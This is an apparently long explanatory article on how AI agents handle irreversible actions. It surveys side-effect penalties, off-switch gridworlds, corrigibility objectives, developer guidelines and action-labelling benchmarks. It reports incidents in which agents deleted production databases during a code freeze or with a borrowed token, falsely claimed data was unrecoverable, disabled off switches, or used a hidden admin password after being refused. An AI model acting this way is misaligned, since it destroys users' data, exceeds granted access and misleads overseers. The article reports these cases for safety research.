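The archive example is a counterexample to the general claim. An expected-value maximiser that knows the owner will answer tomorrow values waiting at 7.2 and deleting at 2, so it waits without a special correction. Li also cites the real-options literature for the rule that an irreversible commitment must meet a higher threshold than an ordinary one. But McDonald and Siegel derived their threshold by maximising expected value over all the dates on which an investor could invest.

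Standard reinforcement learning allows for later choices too. Many methods learn a Q-function, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as it can. This function satisfies

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, *s*′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action *a*′. The maximum is inside the average, as it is on the left side of Good's inequality, so an action that leaves only bad choices gets a low value. A fully trained agent would wait for the archive's owner, as long as it could observe the answer and its reward counted the loss of needed files.

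Li's criticism does apply to agents that take certain shortcuts. The table shows three mistakes, each of which would lead the archive agent to delete the files immediately.

| Mistake | Deleting now | Waiting | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7.2 | None needed |
| Replaces tomorrow's payoffs with their averages | 2 | 1 | Account for what it will learn |
| Looks only at today's payoff | 2 | 0 | Plan further ahead |
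| Leaves the harm out of its objective | 10 | 9 | Change the objective |

Quasi-option value corrects for the use of averages, and *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) addresses short-sighted planning. In its example, a robot that plans one task at a time puts a white block in the blue region during its first task, then has to move the block again when its second task needs that space. The paper's planner estimates the expected cost of future tasks, so it takes the block straight to the white region, at a small extra cost at the start.

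Neither remedy helps an agent whose objective omits the harm. Such an agent can plan perfectly and still delete the archive, because its objective doesn't count the deletion as a loss. Researchers call this the side effects problem. For example, a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything it should leave alone.

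### Relative reachability

Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers tried to replace that list with a general charge for closing off possibilities. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent's total reward at each step is

*r* − β × *d*(*s*; *s*′).

Here *s* is the state the agent has brought about, *s*′ is now a baseline state, *d* measures how far the two differ, and the weight β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes without forbidding them, so an agent making an omelette can still break eggs if the omelette is worth enough.

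The simplest measure considers only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*, meaning the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from *x* to *y*. A discounted version also gives a lower value to states that take longer to reach. The unreachability penalty is 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′). Any irreversible action brings it to its maximum of 1, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, and if it has to break one, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the others.

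Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach. With *n* possible states, it is

*d* = (1/*n*) × Σ max{*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0},

where the sum runs over every state *x*. A small grid shows the difference. Suppose that a corridor is four squares long, with the agent on the first square and a box on the second. The agent can push the box but can't pull it or climb over it. There are six possible arrangements: one with the box on the second square, two with it on the third and three with it on the fourth. At the start, the agent can reach all six.

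| Plan | Arrangements still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the box alone | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Push it one square | 5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Push it two squares | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

Suppose the agent earns 1 for pushing the box to the second square and a bonus of 0.2 for pushing it to the third. If β is 1 and the penalty applies once, at the end, then under relative reachability one push is worth 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, and two pushes are worth 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the agent stops after one. Under the unreachability penalty, one push is worth 0 and two are worth 0.2, so the agent pushes the box to the end of the corridor for the extra 0.2.

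Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. To reach its goal, the agent had to push a box either into a corner, where it would be stuck, or to one side. The agent always chose the corner with the unreachability penalty, but almost always chose the side with relative reachability.

### What should the agent be compared with?

The obvious baseline is the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to block changes that people make. In one of the 2018 tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, every state that contains the sushi becomes unreachable. An agent penalised for this loss takes the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, an agent using relative reachability with this baseline scored 0, while an agent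 with no penalty scored 0.8.

Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline removes its reason to interfere, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another test, the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. An agent penalized using discounted relative reachability collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. It scored 0, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no penalty. In both tests, an agent with a badly chosen baseline did worse than one with no penalty.

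A third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. The penalty for each action then applies once, when the agent acts, and an agent using this baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour in the tests. The baseline needs an adjustment for delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. The agent therefore has to simulate and compare the futures that follow from acting and from doing nothing.

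Even this adjustment misses some delayed harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to leave a house, where wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for this when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once it is outside, the default outcome is a broken vase, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted gives it a reason, because the vase would be intact in that world.

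Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both restore what would have happened without the agent. The baseline can't be used to distinguish them because it records only what would have happened, not whether that would have been good.

Doing nothing is an especially poor baseline when inaction is dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so a stepwise inaction baseline would not penalize a self-driving car for spilling coffee over its seats, since the crash would have ruined them anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline of following the road, but admit that such baselines are hard to define without reference to a particular task.

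### Attainable utility and the off switch

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the ability to reach states with the ability to achieve goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do on the *i*-th of these after taking action *a*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward is

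*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅),

where *R* is the task reward and λ (lambda) is the penalty's weight. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards. They call the method attainable utility preservation. It can work with random goals because an action such as breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including whatever the designers forgot to mention. In one test world, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

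The vertical bars mean that the agent is also penalized for becoming more able to achieve its auxiliary goals. This matters when someone is about to switch the agent off, because it can achieve nothing after a shutdown. Disabling the switch therefore greatly increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where the episode ends unless the agent disables an off switch within two steps. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone, even though it can't reach its goal in that time. They used four other gridworlds to test whether the agent would wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet already moving towards somebody. The table shows which agents behaved well.

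| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, with planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, without planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same, compared with starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same, compared with never acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
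| Same, penalising losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent without planning failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead when calculating the penalty. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the tests' discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. But an agent that does nothing for one step could still disable the switch at the next, so it calculates a difference of only 1 between disabling the switch now and doing nothing. The last three agents also plan ahead. They simulated nine steps, which was long enough for the shutdown to appear in the comparison.

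Krakovna and colleagues ran the same off-switch test with the never-acting baseline. The agent disabled the switch when it was penalized only for losses, but not when it was penalized for any change, whether the penalty measured reachability or attainable utility.

This agent leaves its off switch alone because it incurs a large penalty for changing what would otherwise happen, not because it treats an impending shutdown as evidence that its plan is bad, as the robot in the off-switch game does. It would incur a similar penalty for a rescue. If a tank will burst unless the agent opens a valve, opening it keeps many goals achievable that inaction would put out of reach, and the agent is penalized for that difference. The penalty that protects the off switch therefore also makes the agent slower to prevent accidents.

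### Preserving the next task

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues derives a penalty from the assumption that somebody may want the agent to do another task in the same place afterwards. When it finishes its current task, the agent receives an extra reward of

β × Σ *F*(*i*) × *Vᵢ*(*s*),

where *F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task will be *i*. *Vᵢ*(*s*) is the average of γ^*N*, with *N* the number of steps the agent would need to complete that task from state *s*. (It also receives a small share of this reward at each earlier step.) An agent that has broken the vase loses the value of every future task that involves it. The older method of rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state is a special case with only one future task.

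This reward alone would still lead the agent to take the sushi, since some future tasks might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents could have finished it, which replaces *N* with the larger of the two agents' step counts. They prove that in a world without randomness, doing nothing then earns at least as much of the extra reward as any other behaviour, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

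They compared the methods in five gridworlds. The last two are versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent collects coins and can get them faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. The table shows how many times per episode, on average, the agent interfered with the sushi or, in the other worlds, caused a side effect.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
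|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Returning to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for returning to the start failed whenever the task itself required an irreversible step. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the agent loses the whole reward when it collects its first coin and then has no reason to be careful with the boxes. The future-task method did much better, but the exact calculation ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle, and the neural network's estimates became less reliable as the puzzles grew.

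In a world without randomness, the future-task method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the never-acting baseline. An agent using it should therefore also tend to put a rescued vase back on the belt, a case the 2020 tests did not include.

### Side effects in a larger world

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid creating or removing certain patterns, and it can easily destroy others unrelated to its task. Agents trained only on the task performed well but caused large side effects.

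In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary reward. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to summarise what the agent saw as one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained by the same standard algorithm without a penalty.

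| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns among more fragile ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the task. These results show that it doesn't have to for agents that are still imperfect at the task, perhaps because the penalty happened to guide their learning. Agents trained with a cruder penalty, for any cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects on two of the tasks but also earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, they usually earned no reward.

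The numbers come from levels on which the agents had trained, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would behave on unfamiliar ones. The penalty also affects only what an agent eventually learns to do, and the agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning.

### Learning which actions can be undone

To calculate relative reachability exactly, an agent has to compare every state with every other, and a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, proposed an approach that learns from experience and needs less computation. They define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability with which the agent could later return to the state it was in before acting.

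To estimate this, they show a neural network two moments from the same run in random order and train it to tell which came first. The order is obvious if a vase is intact in one and broken in the other, because broken vases don't become whole again. But if the two moments differ only in whether the agent is in the hall or the kitchen, and it often walks between them, the network can only guess. An action therefore looks irreversible if the network, given the states before and after it, confidently puts them in the right order.

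Let φ be the probability that the agent, behaving as it currently does, returns to its earlier state after an action. Let φ̄ be the network's estimate, assuming perfect training, of how often the earlier state comes second. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

φ̄ ≥ φ/2.

An estimate near zero therefore means that the agent rarely goes back, which may be only because it never tries. If an agent always walks from the hall to the kitchen and stops there, the kitchen will look impossible to leave, even if the agent could walk back.

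They reduce this problem by requiring the agent to try every action with probability at least ρ (rho). An action that the agent could undo in *K* steps then has an estimate of at least ρ^*K*/2. But this guarantee is weak for actions that take several steps to undo. If an agent with four possible actions picks one at random 10 percent of the time, ρ is 0.025. For an action that takes three steps to undo, the guaranteed minimum is then about 8 in a million, which no one could distinguish from zero in practice.

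An agent can use estimates of reversibility in two ways. It can be penalized for transitions that seem hard to reverse, but it will still make them if the reward is large enough. Or it can reject any action whose estimate is below a threshold and pick another, which is safer but also rules out irreversible steps that the task needs. Grinsztajn and colleagues report agents that never failed and caused no side effects in simple simulated tasks, even without access to the task's reward.

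Later work built on these estimates. The system in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) learns to recognise states it can't recover from and uses this to decide when to call for human help. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) replaced the neural network with a count of how often the agent returned to a state within a fixed number of steps. Each action carries a penalty of λ × (1 − Φ), where Φ is this estimated frequency. When an action turns out much worse than expected, the system also returns the agent to its previous state.

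In a simulation where the agent walks along a cliff, this reduced falls by more than 99.8 percent and raised the average reward by 55 percent. Sorstkins and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from putting the agent back. That requires a way to undo the mistake, which exists in a simulation but not when an agent has emailed private records to a stranger. Researchers are still working on how to measure the problem, and *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that learn without anyone resetting their environment.

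These methods can help an agent learn which of its actions it can undo, but not which irreversible actions are harmful. Permanently deleting a computer virus would get the same score as permanently deleting somebody's family photographs.

### How large should the penalty be?

In the corridor example, the agent pushes the box twice if the weight β is below 0.6 and does not move it at all if β is above 6. Designers therefore have to choose a weight in between, and the right range depends on the task. In the 2019 gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode and the agent's ability to achieve any auxiliary goal, so finishing the task was worth only 1 − λ. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when the weight was high.

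In the 2018 tests, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the one that gave the best results on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. Designers of a real system don't have such a measure. If they did, they would use it as the objective. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This is safer, but someone still has to notice the side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a related penalty whose weight rises after each observed violation and falls otherwise, so that violations stay near a chosen rate.

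A fixed weight on irreversibility can't replace quasi-option value, because quasi-option value depends on what the agent will learn. Suppose the archive agent's objective counts storage space but not the loss of needed files. The agent values deletion at 10 today and 9 tomorrow, whatever the owner says. Since the owner's answer can't change the agent's choice, quasi-option value is zero for this agent, and better planning won't make it wait for the answer.

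If the designers subtract a fixed penalty *c* for deleting the archive, deletion is worth 10 − *c* to the agent today and 9 − *c* tomorrow. The agent deletes the archive today if *c* is below 10 and never deletes it if *c* is above 10. No value of *c* makes the agent wait for the owner's answer and then follow it. To do that, the agent's objective has to change when the owner replies, for example because the agent is unsure what people want and treats the reply as evidence.

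An agent that already counts the harm of an irreversible action doesn't need an added charge for irreversibility, and the charge can make it too cautious. If the owner will never say whether the files are needed, quasi-option value is zero, but any charge above 2 still makes the agent keep them forever. If the owner will answer tomorrow, a charge above 9 makes the agent keep the files even after it learns that nobody needs them.

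The future-task method comes closest to an option value. It finds the best the agent could do on each possible task and then averages the results, which is the same order of operations as in Good's theorem. In effect, it assumes that the agent will learn what people want next before it starts. But the method also assumes that another task will always come. If the company is about to close and nobody will open its files again, the agent still loses reward for deleting them, unless the designers have adjusted the probabilities of future tasks to reflect this.

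### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an objective for corrigible agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. The objective is a weighted sum of five scores, with the weights so far apart that no gain on the task can make up for a violation of any of the other four, so the agent doesn't trade caution against the task. The weights in the table are an example that meets Nayebi's conditions for a single decision.

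| Part | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 100 |
| Access to the off switch | Minus any change in the chance that the switch works | 75 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 50 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in its auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing | 40 |
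| Task | Between −1 and 1 | 1 |

The low-impact score is a version of attainable utility preservation for an agent that can't observe everything. Its weight must be more than 2*B*/*k* times the task's weight, where *B* is the largest possible task score and *k* is the smallest impact that the agent must treat as a violation. If *B* is 1 and *k* is 0.1, the low-impact score must have more than 20 times the task's weight. To rule out impacts as small as 0.001, it must have more than 2,000 times the task's weight.

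Nayebi proves that in a single decision, the best policy for such an agent is always to propose its action and wait, leave the off switch working, tell the truth and keep its impact as low as possible. The agent considers the task only when choosing between plans that do equally well on everything else. The objective rewards deference directly, so the agent defers even if the overseer makes mistakes or knows less than it does, unlike in the original off-switch game. This also avoids the problem of fully updated deference.

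The agent still maximises expected value, but with a different objective. Its caution no longer depends on whether waiting is worthwhile, so it may wait when acting would be better. In Neth's hotel example, booking at once is worth 40, while asking Alice is worth only about 24 if she gives the wrong answer 40 percent of the time. This agent would ask anyway. It would also wait for permission from the toddler in the self-driving car.

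Putting low impact strictly above the task has a larger downside. Deleting the archive makes any auxiliary goal that needs the files harder to achieve. If this changes the low-impact score by 0.1, the agent loses 40 × 0.1 = 4, while the task can make a difference of at most 2. The agent would therefore propose leaving the files alone, even after the owner has said that nobody needs them. An agent that balances impact against reward can still do a task that requires some impact, but this one can't.

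Obedience doesn't guarantee good results either. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet all the requirements for a single decision and still make people worse off on average. To rule this out, the overseer must switch the agent off whenever its plan is worse than a shutdown, and a shutdown must not be harmful on average.

The guarantees also weaken when the agent has to learn its objective. With the example weights, the total score runs from −266 to 151. If the agent plans perfectly but its learned score is off by up to 0.05, the proven upper limit on the chance of a violation in one decision is about 11 percent. The true chance may be much lower.

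Over many steps, the proof works only for extremely impatient agents. It relies on three safety margins, the amounts by which the weights satisfy their conditions. Each margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. The smallest margin is at most a fifth of that sum, so γ must be below 1/11. Such an agent values a reward one step from now at less than a tenth of the same reward today, which makes it of little use for long projects. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but this can't solve the problem because the required margins grow along with the weights.

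Benavoli and colleagues avoid the same difficulty by giving shutdown orders absolute priority. Extending that priority to all four safety scores would remove the limit on patience, but the agent would then give up any task, however valuable, to avoid even the smallest expected violation.

The 2025 paper calls the design implementable and suggests how to measure each part in a language model, for example by scoring truthfulness with tests of factual accuracy. In a version published in February 2026, Nayebi describes it more cautiously as a guide to what developers should try to estimate, not a ready-made solution for current language models.

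## Do today's AI agents treat irreversible actions differently?

A researcher can add a penalty for irreversible steps to a gridworld agent's objective, but a language-model agent has no such formula to edit. In a language-model agent, a model such as Claude or GPT reads a request in ordinary language and chooses which software tools to use, for example to delete a file, send an email or change a database. How careful the agent is with irreversible actions depends on its training, its written instructions and the limits that other software puts on its tools.

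### What developers ask of their models

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should take special care with potentially destructive actions. Anthropic reasons that the moment before such an action is usually when stopping for human confirmation is most worthwhile. But waiting for a person can add a lot of time to a long task, so Claude should also look for ways to ask while it continues other work, or to make its choices easy to reverse.

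OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that an agent should be careful when a user's goals are unclear and limit the "expected irreversible costs" of misunderstanding the request. It should prefer steps it can easily reverse itself to steps the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it should prepare for failure or interruption, for instance by making a backup or doing a dry run. Every task also needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead.

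These instructions cover both the expected harm that waiting avoids and the expected loss from delay, the two quantities in the bad-news principle. The phrase "expected irreversible costs" refers to the harm. On delay, OpenAI notes that confirming every step would often be impractical, and that people asked to confirm trivial actions may start approving everything automatically. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the advice on side effects as a set of considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and effectively. Neither document gives weights for the two sides, so the model has to estimate them.

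The advice about backups changes the calculation without requiring a better estimate. If the archive agent could restore the files without losing any value, deleting at once would be worth 8, compared with 7.2 for waiting a day. Making a backup first is therefore better than waiting for the owner if the backup reduces the value of deleting by less than 0.8.

OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the version of 29 October 2026 has clearer guidance on oversight and side effects. Written guidance also differs from behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its production models did not yet fully follow the document. (Whether models accept being interrupted is a separate question, on which tests have given mixed results.)

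### Agents that deleted databases

In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should be changed. The agent deleted the application's production database, which held its live data, and then told him that a rollback was impossible. Replit's rollback feature restored the data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes this case and two later ones. The code freeze ruled out the deletion, and the agent could have asked the founder before acting, since it was working with him. It was also wrong that the loss was permanent, and a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

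In April 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it found that its credentials didn't match. This was a natural point to stop and report the problem. Instead, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file, with wider powers than the task needed, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database and the backups on the same volume. The hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from its own backups and then changed its software to delay deletions. Like the quarantine for the archive, this delay protects the data even if the agent never hesitates.

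In the third case, from February 2026, the agent deleted a database and its automatic snapshots. The data was restored a day later from another snapshot that Amazon's support staff held. All three recoveries relied on copies or tools that the agent could not reach.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files. It reports that 40 percent of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable, including 23 percent in which the user lost everything affected. People may be more likely to report serious losses, so these figures don't show how often an agent's mistakes are permanent.

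Kaya and colleagues also tested what determines the damage. They gave six small models 9,468 trials on nine kinds of database, with hazards that the instructions didn't mention. One task asked the agent to tidy a database by removing everything not on a list, and the list left out a backup copy of the customers' orders. With standard settings, the share of trials that ended in permanent loss ranged from 3.0 to 16.8 percent across models and from zero to 15 percent across databases. Apache Cassandra, the database with no permanent losses in 432 trials, automatically takes a snapshot before anyone deletes or empties a table.

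The choice of database therefore mattered about as much as the choice of model. But in more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only the backup copy. The test setup also discarded the change log that might have allowed MySQL, one of the worst performers, to recover. Most of the models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, so their error rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents.

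Some trials resembled the PocketOS case. The researchers hid an administrator's password in one of the tables and gave the agents limited permissions. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. Agents mostly used the password after the database refused a request, so they treated the refusal as an obstacle, though it was also a sign that they should ask.

### Labelling actions by how well they can be undone

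An agent can't weigh irreversibility if it doesn't know which of its tools have permanent effects. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes according to what happens if the user later changes their mind.

| Class | Example | If the user's request changes |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Creating a file | The agent undoes it exactly, usually at a small cost |
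| Compensable | Booking a ticket that has a cancellation fee | Some cost is unavoidable |
| Irreversible | Deleting data that has no backup | The agent can't fully meet the new request |

The classes determine how far an agent should go back when a user changes the request partway through. The agent finds its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns to the point just before it, and repairs what it can. In 1,008 simulated runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this gave results about as good as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The method limits the damage from a change of plan, but it doesn't make the agent hesitate before an irreversible step.

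Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They claim that if the ratio is 0.75, at least a quarter of the agent's actions will on average have unavoidable costs. This doesn't follow, because the ratio counts tools, not how often the agent uses them. A task with three harmless tools and one destructive one has a ratio of 0.75 even if the agent uses the destructive tool only once in a thousand steps.

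The same tool can also be reversible in one case and irreversible in another. Overwriting a file, for example, is reversible only if the agent has saved the old version. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, therefore use rules that take account of what the agent asks a tool to do, and they require a record of the earlier state. They labelled 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Their draft labels disagreed with the tool makers' labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. A reviewer working with AI help approved ratings for 148 tools, and only 75 of these matched the draft. Since labels disagree this often, an agent that relies on them will sometimes be wrong about what it can undo.

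*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classes with a score between 0 and 1. A person who knows the software describes in advance how to undo each tool's effects. An action that can be fully reversed scores *w*, the person's confidence in the description. An action that can be only partly repaired scores *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* is the share lost, for example to a cancellation fee. An irreversible action scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks the sequence if that score is below 0.80. For example, if the person is 90 percent confident that a booking can be cancelled with a loss of 25 percent, the score is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the system blocks the booking.

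This score measures only how much the agent could recover. It leaves out the harm from delay and the probability that anyone will want to reverse the action. An agent needs both to decide whether waiting is worthwhile. Using only the weakest step's score also ignores how losses add up across steps. One step that loses 25 percent fails, but ten steps that each lose 15 percent all pass if *w* is 1.

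Kang and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They made 150 attempts with each of six models for each business, and average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the strongest model fell from 0.66 to 0.54. On the shop's tasks, gpt-oss-120B, one of the two open models that did best without the system, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Reward measures whether the agent finished the job, not how much harm the system prevented, so some of the lost reward may have been worth giving up. But the tested version refuses an action outright instead of asking the customer, so the customer loses the benefit even of an action they really want. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks for confirmation,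 but they have no comparable results for it.

The cost of reversal, which was the repair cost in the archive example, is more useful for the decision. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, define two versions of it for actions with uncertain results. The weak budget is the lowest cost of a successful way back from the worst outcome. The strong budget is the most that a guaranteed way back could cost.

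They illustrate the difference with a shopping agent. Returning an item costs 10 and every other step costs 1. Putting an item in the basket has a strong budget of 1, because the agent can undo it in one step, either by removing the item or, if it sold out first, by searching again. Once an order has shipped, getting back to a full basket means returning the item, searching for it and adding it again, which costs 12 in total. But the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it, so the strong budget has no upper limit.

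Canonaco and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for actions without an acceptable strong budget. That rule can be too cautious because their models contain no probabilities. Suppose the item sells out on 20 percent of attempts. Each attempt costs 2, and success takes 1.25 attempts on average, so the expected cost of reversing the order is 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. If asking the user first reduces the value of a wanted order by 1, and the user always answers correctly, the agent should ask only when the chance that the order is unwanted exceeds 1/13.5, or about 7 percent. An agent that is 99 percent sure the order is wanted should therefore place it without asking, even though the worst-case cost of reversing it has no limit.

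### Deciding when to step back

To use such a threshold, an agent needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own probabilities can provide that estimate. A language model produces text in small pieces and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. In their system, a small model proposes an action, and a larger, more expensive model decides instead if the small model's probabilities are too spread out or too low. They call this deferral, although no person is involved.

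The researchers first collected 2,411 steps from simulated household tasks and had another model, GPT-5.2, judge which were mistakes. Their best uncertainty score was higher for a randomly chosen mistaken step than for a randomly chosen correct one about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Scores calculated from the agent's written reasoning did worse than those calculated from the action itself.

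The full tests used 400 household tasks and 200 small mazes, with at most 50 steps each. The table shows success rates with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

| | Household tasks | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68% | 86% |
| Hands over at random | 77% | 93% |
| Hands over when uncertain | 81% | 95% |

GPT-5.2 alone succeeded on 78 percent of the household tasks, and handing over about 15 percent of decisions was enough to match it. But most of the improvement also appeared when the small model handed over decisions at random. The uncertainty score added only 4 percentage points on the household tasks and 2 in the mazes, not much more than the statistical error. Piatrashyn and colleagues set their threshold to get a chosen number of calls to the large model per task. This controls spending, but the threshold doesn't depend on whether the next action is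 reversible, like opening a cupboard, or irreversible, like stepping into lava.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, come closer to the option-value calculation. At each turn, their agent can ask the user, search for information, make a change that it can undo, or make one that it can't. The value of each choice is

*s* − λ*c* − η*r*,

where *s* is the chance of completing the task, *c* is the cost of the interaction and *r* is the chance of making an irreversible change without the required permission. The weights λ (lambda) and η (eta) set the importance of the last two. Asking is better than acting when the improvement in *s* and *r* is worth more than the extra cost.

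Records of past tasks show only the results of the choices the agent made. Liu, Jiao and colleagues therefore copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried each permitted choice in its own copy, and let the agent finish the task each time. They used the 3,115 results to train a small model to select the kind of action the main agent should take next.

The main agent did best when the small model didn't overrule it too often. The final version permanently hands control back to the main agent once it has made the same recommendation three times in a row. It raised the overall score by at most 0.0575 and beat rules adapted from two earlier systems by about 0.15 and 0.14. Only 218 of the training results come from irreversible changes, and each choice was tried once, so the data provide little evidence about rare disasters.

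Those results also give reason to doubt asking the user as a safeguard. After the agent asked the user at a decision point, it went on to make an unauthorised irreversible change 4.3 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent after it made an irreversible change at that point. The comparison is rough because an irreversible change was possible at relatively few of the decision points. But asking once protects the user only at that moment, and the same agent keeps acting afterwards.

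### Do agents stop when they should?

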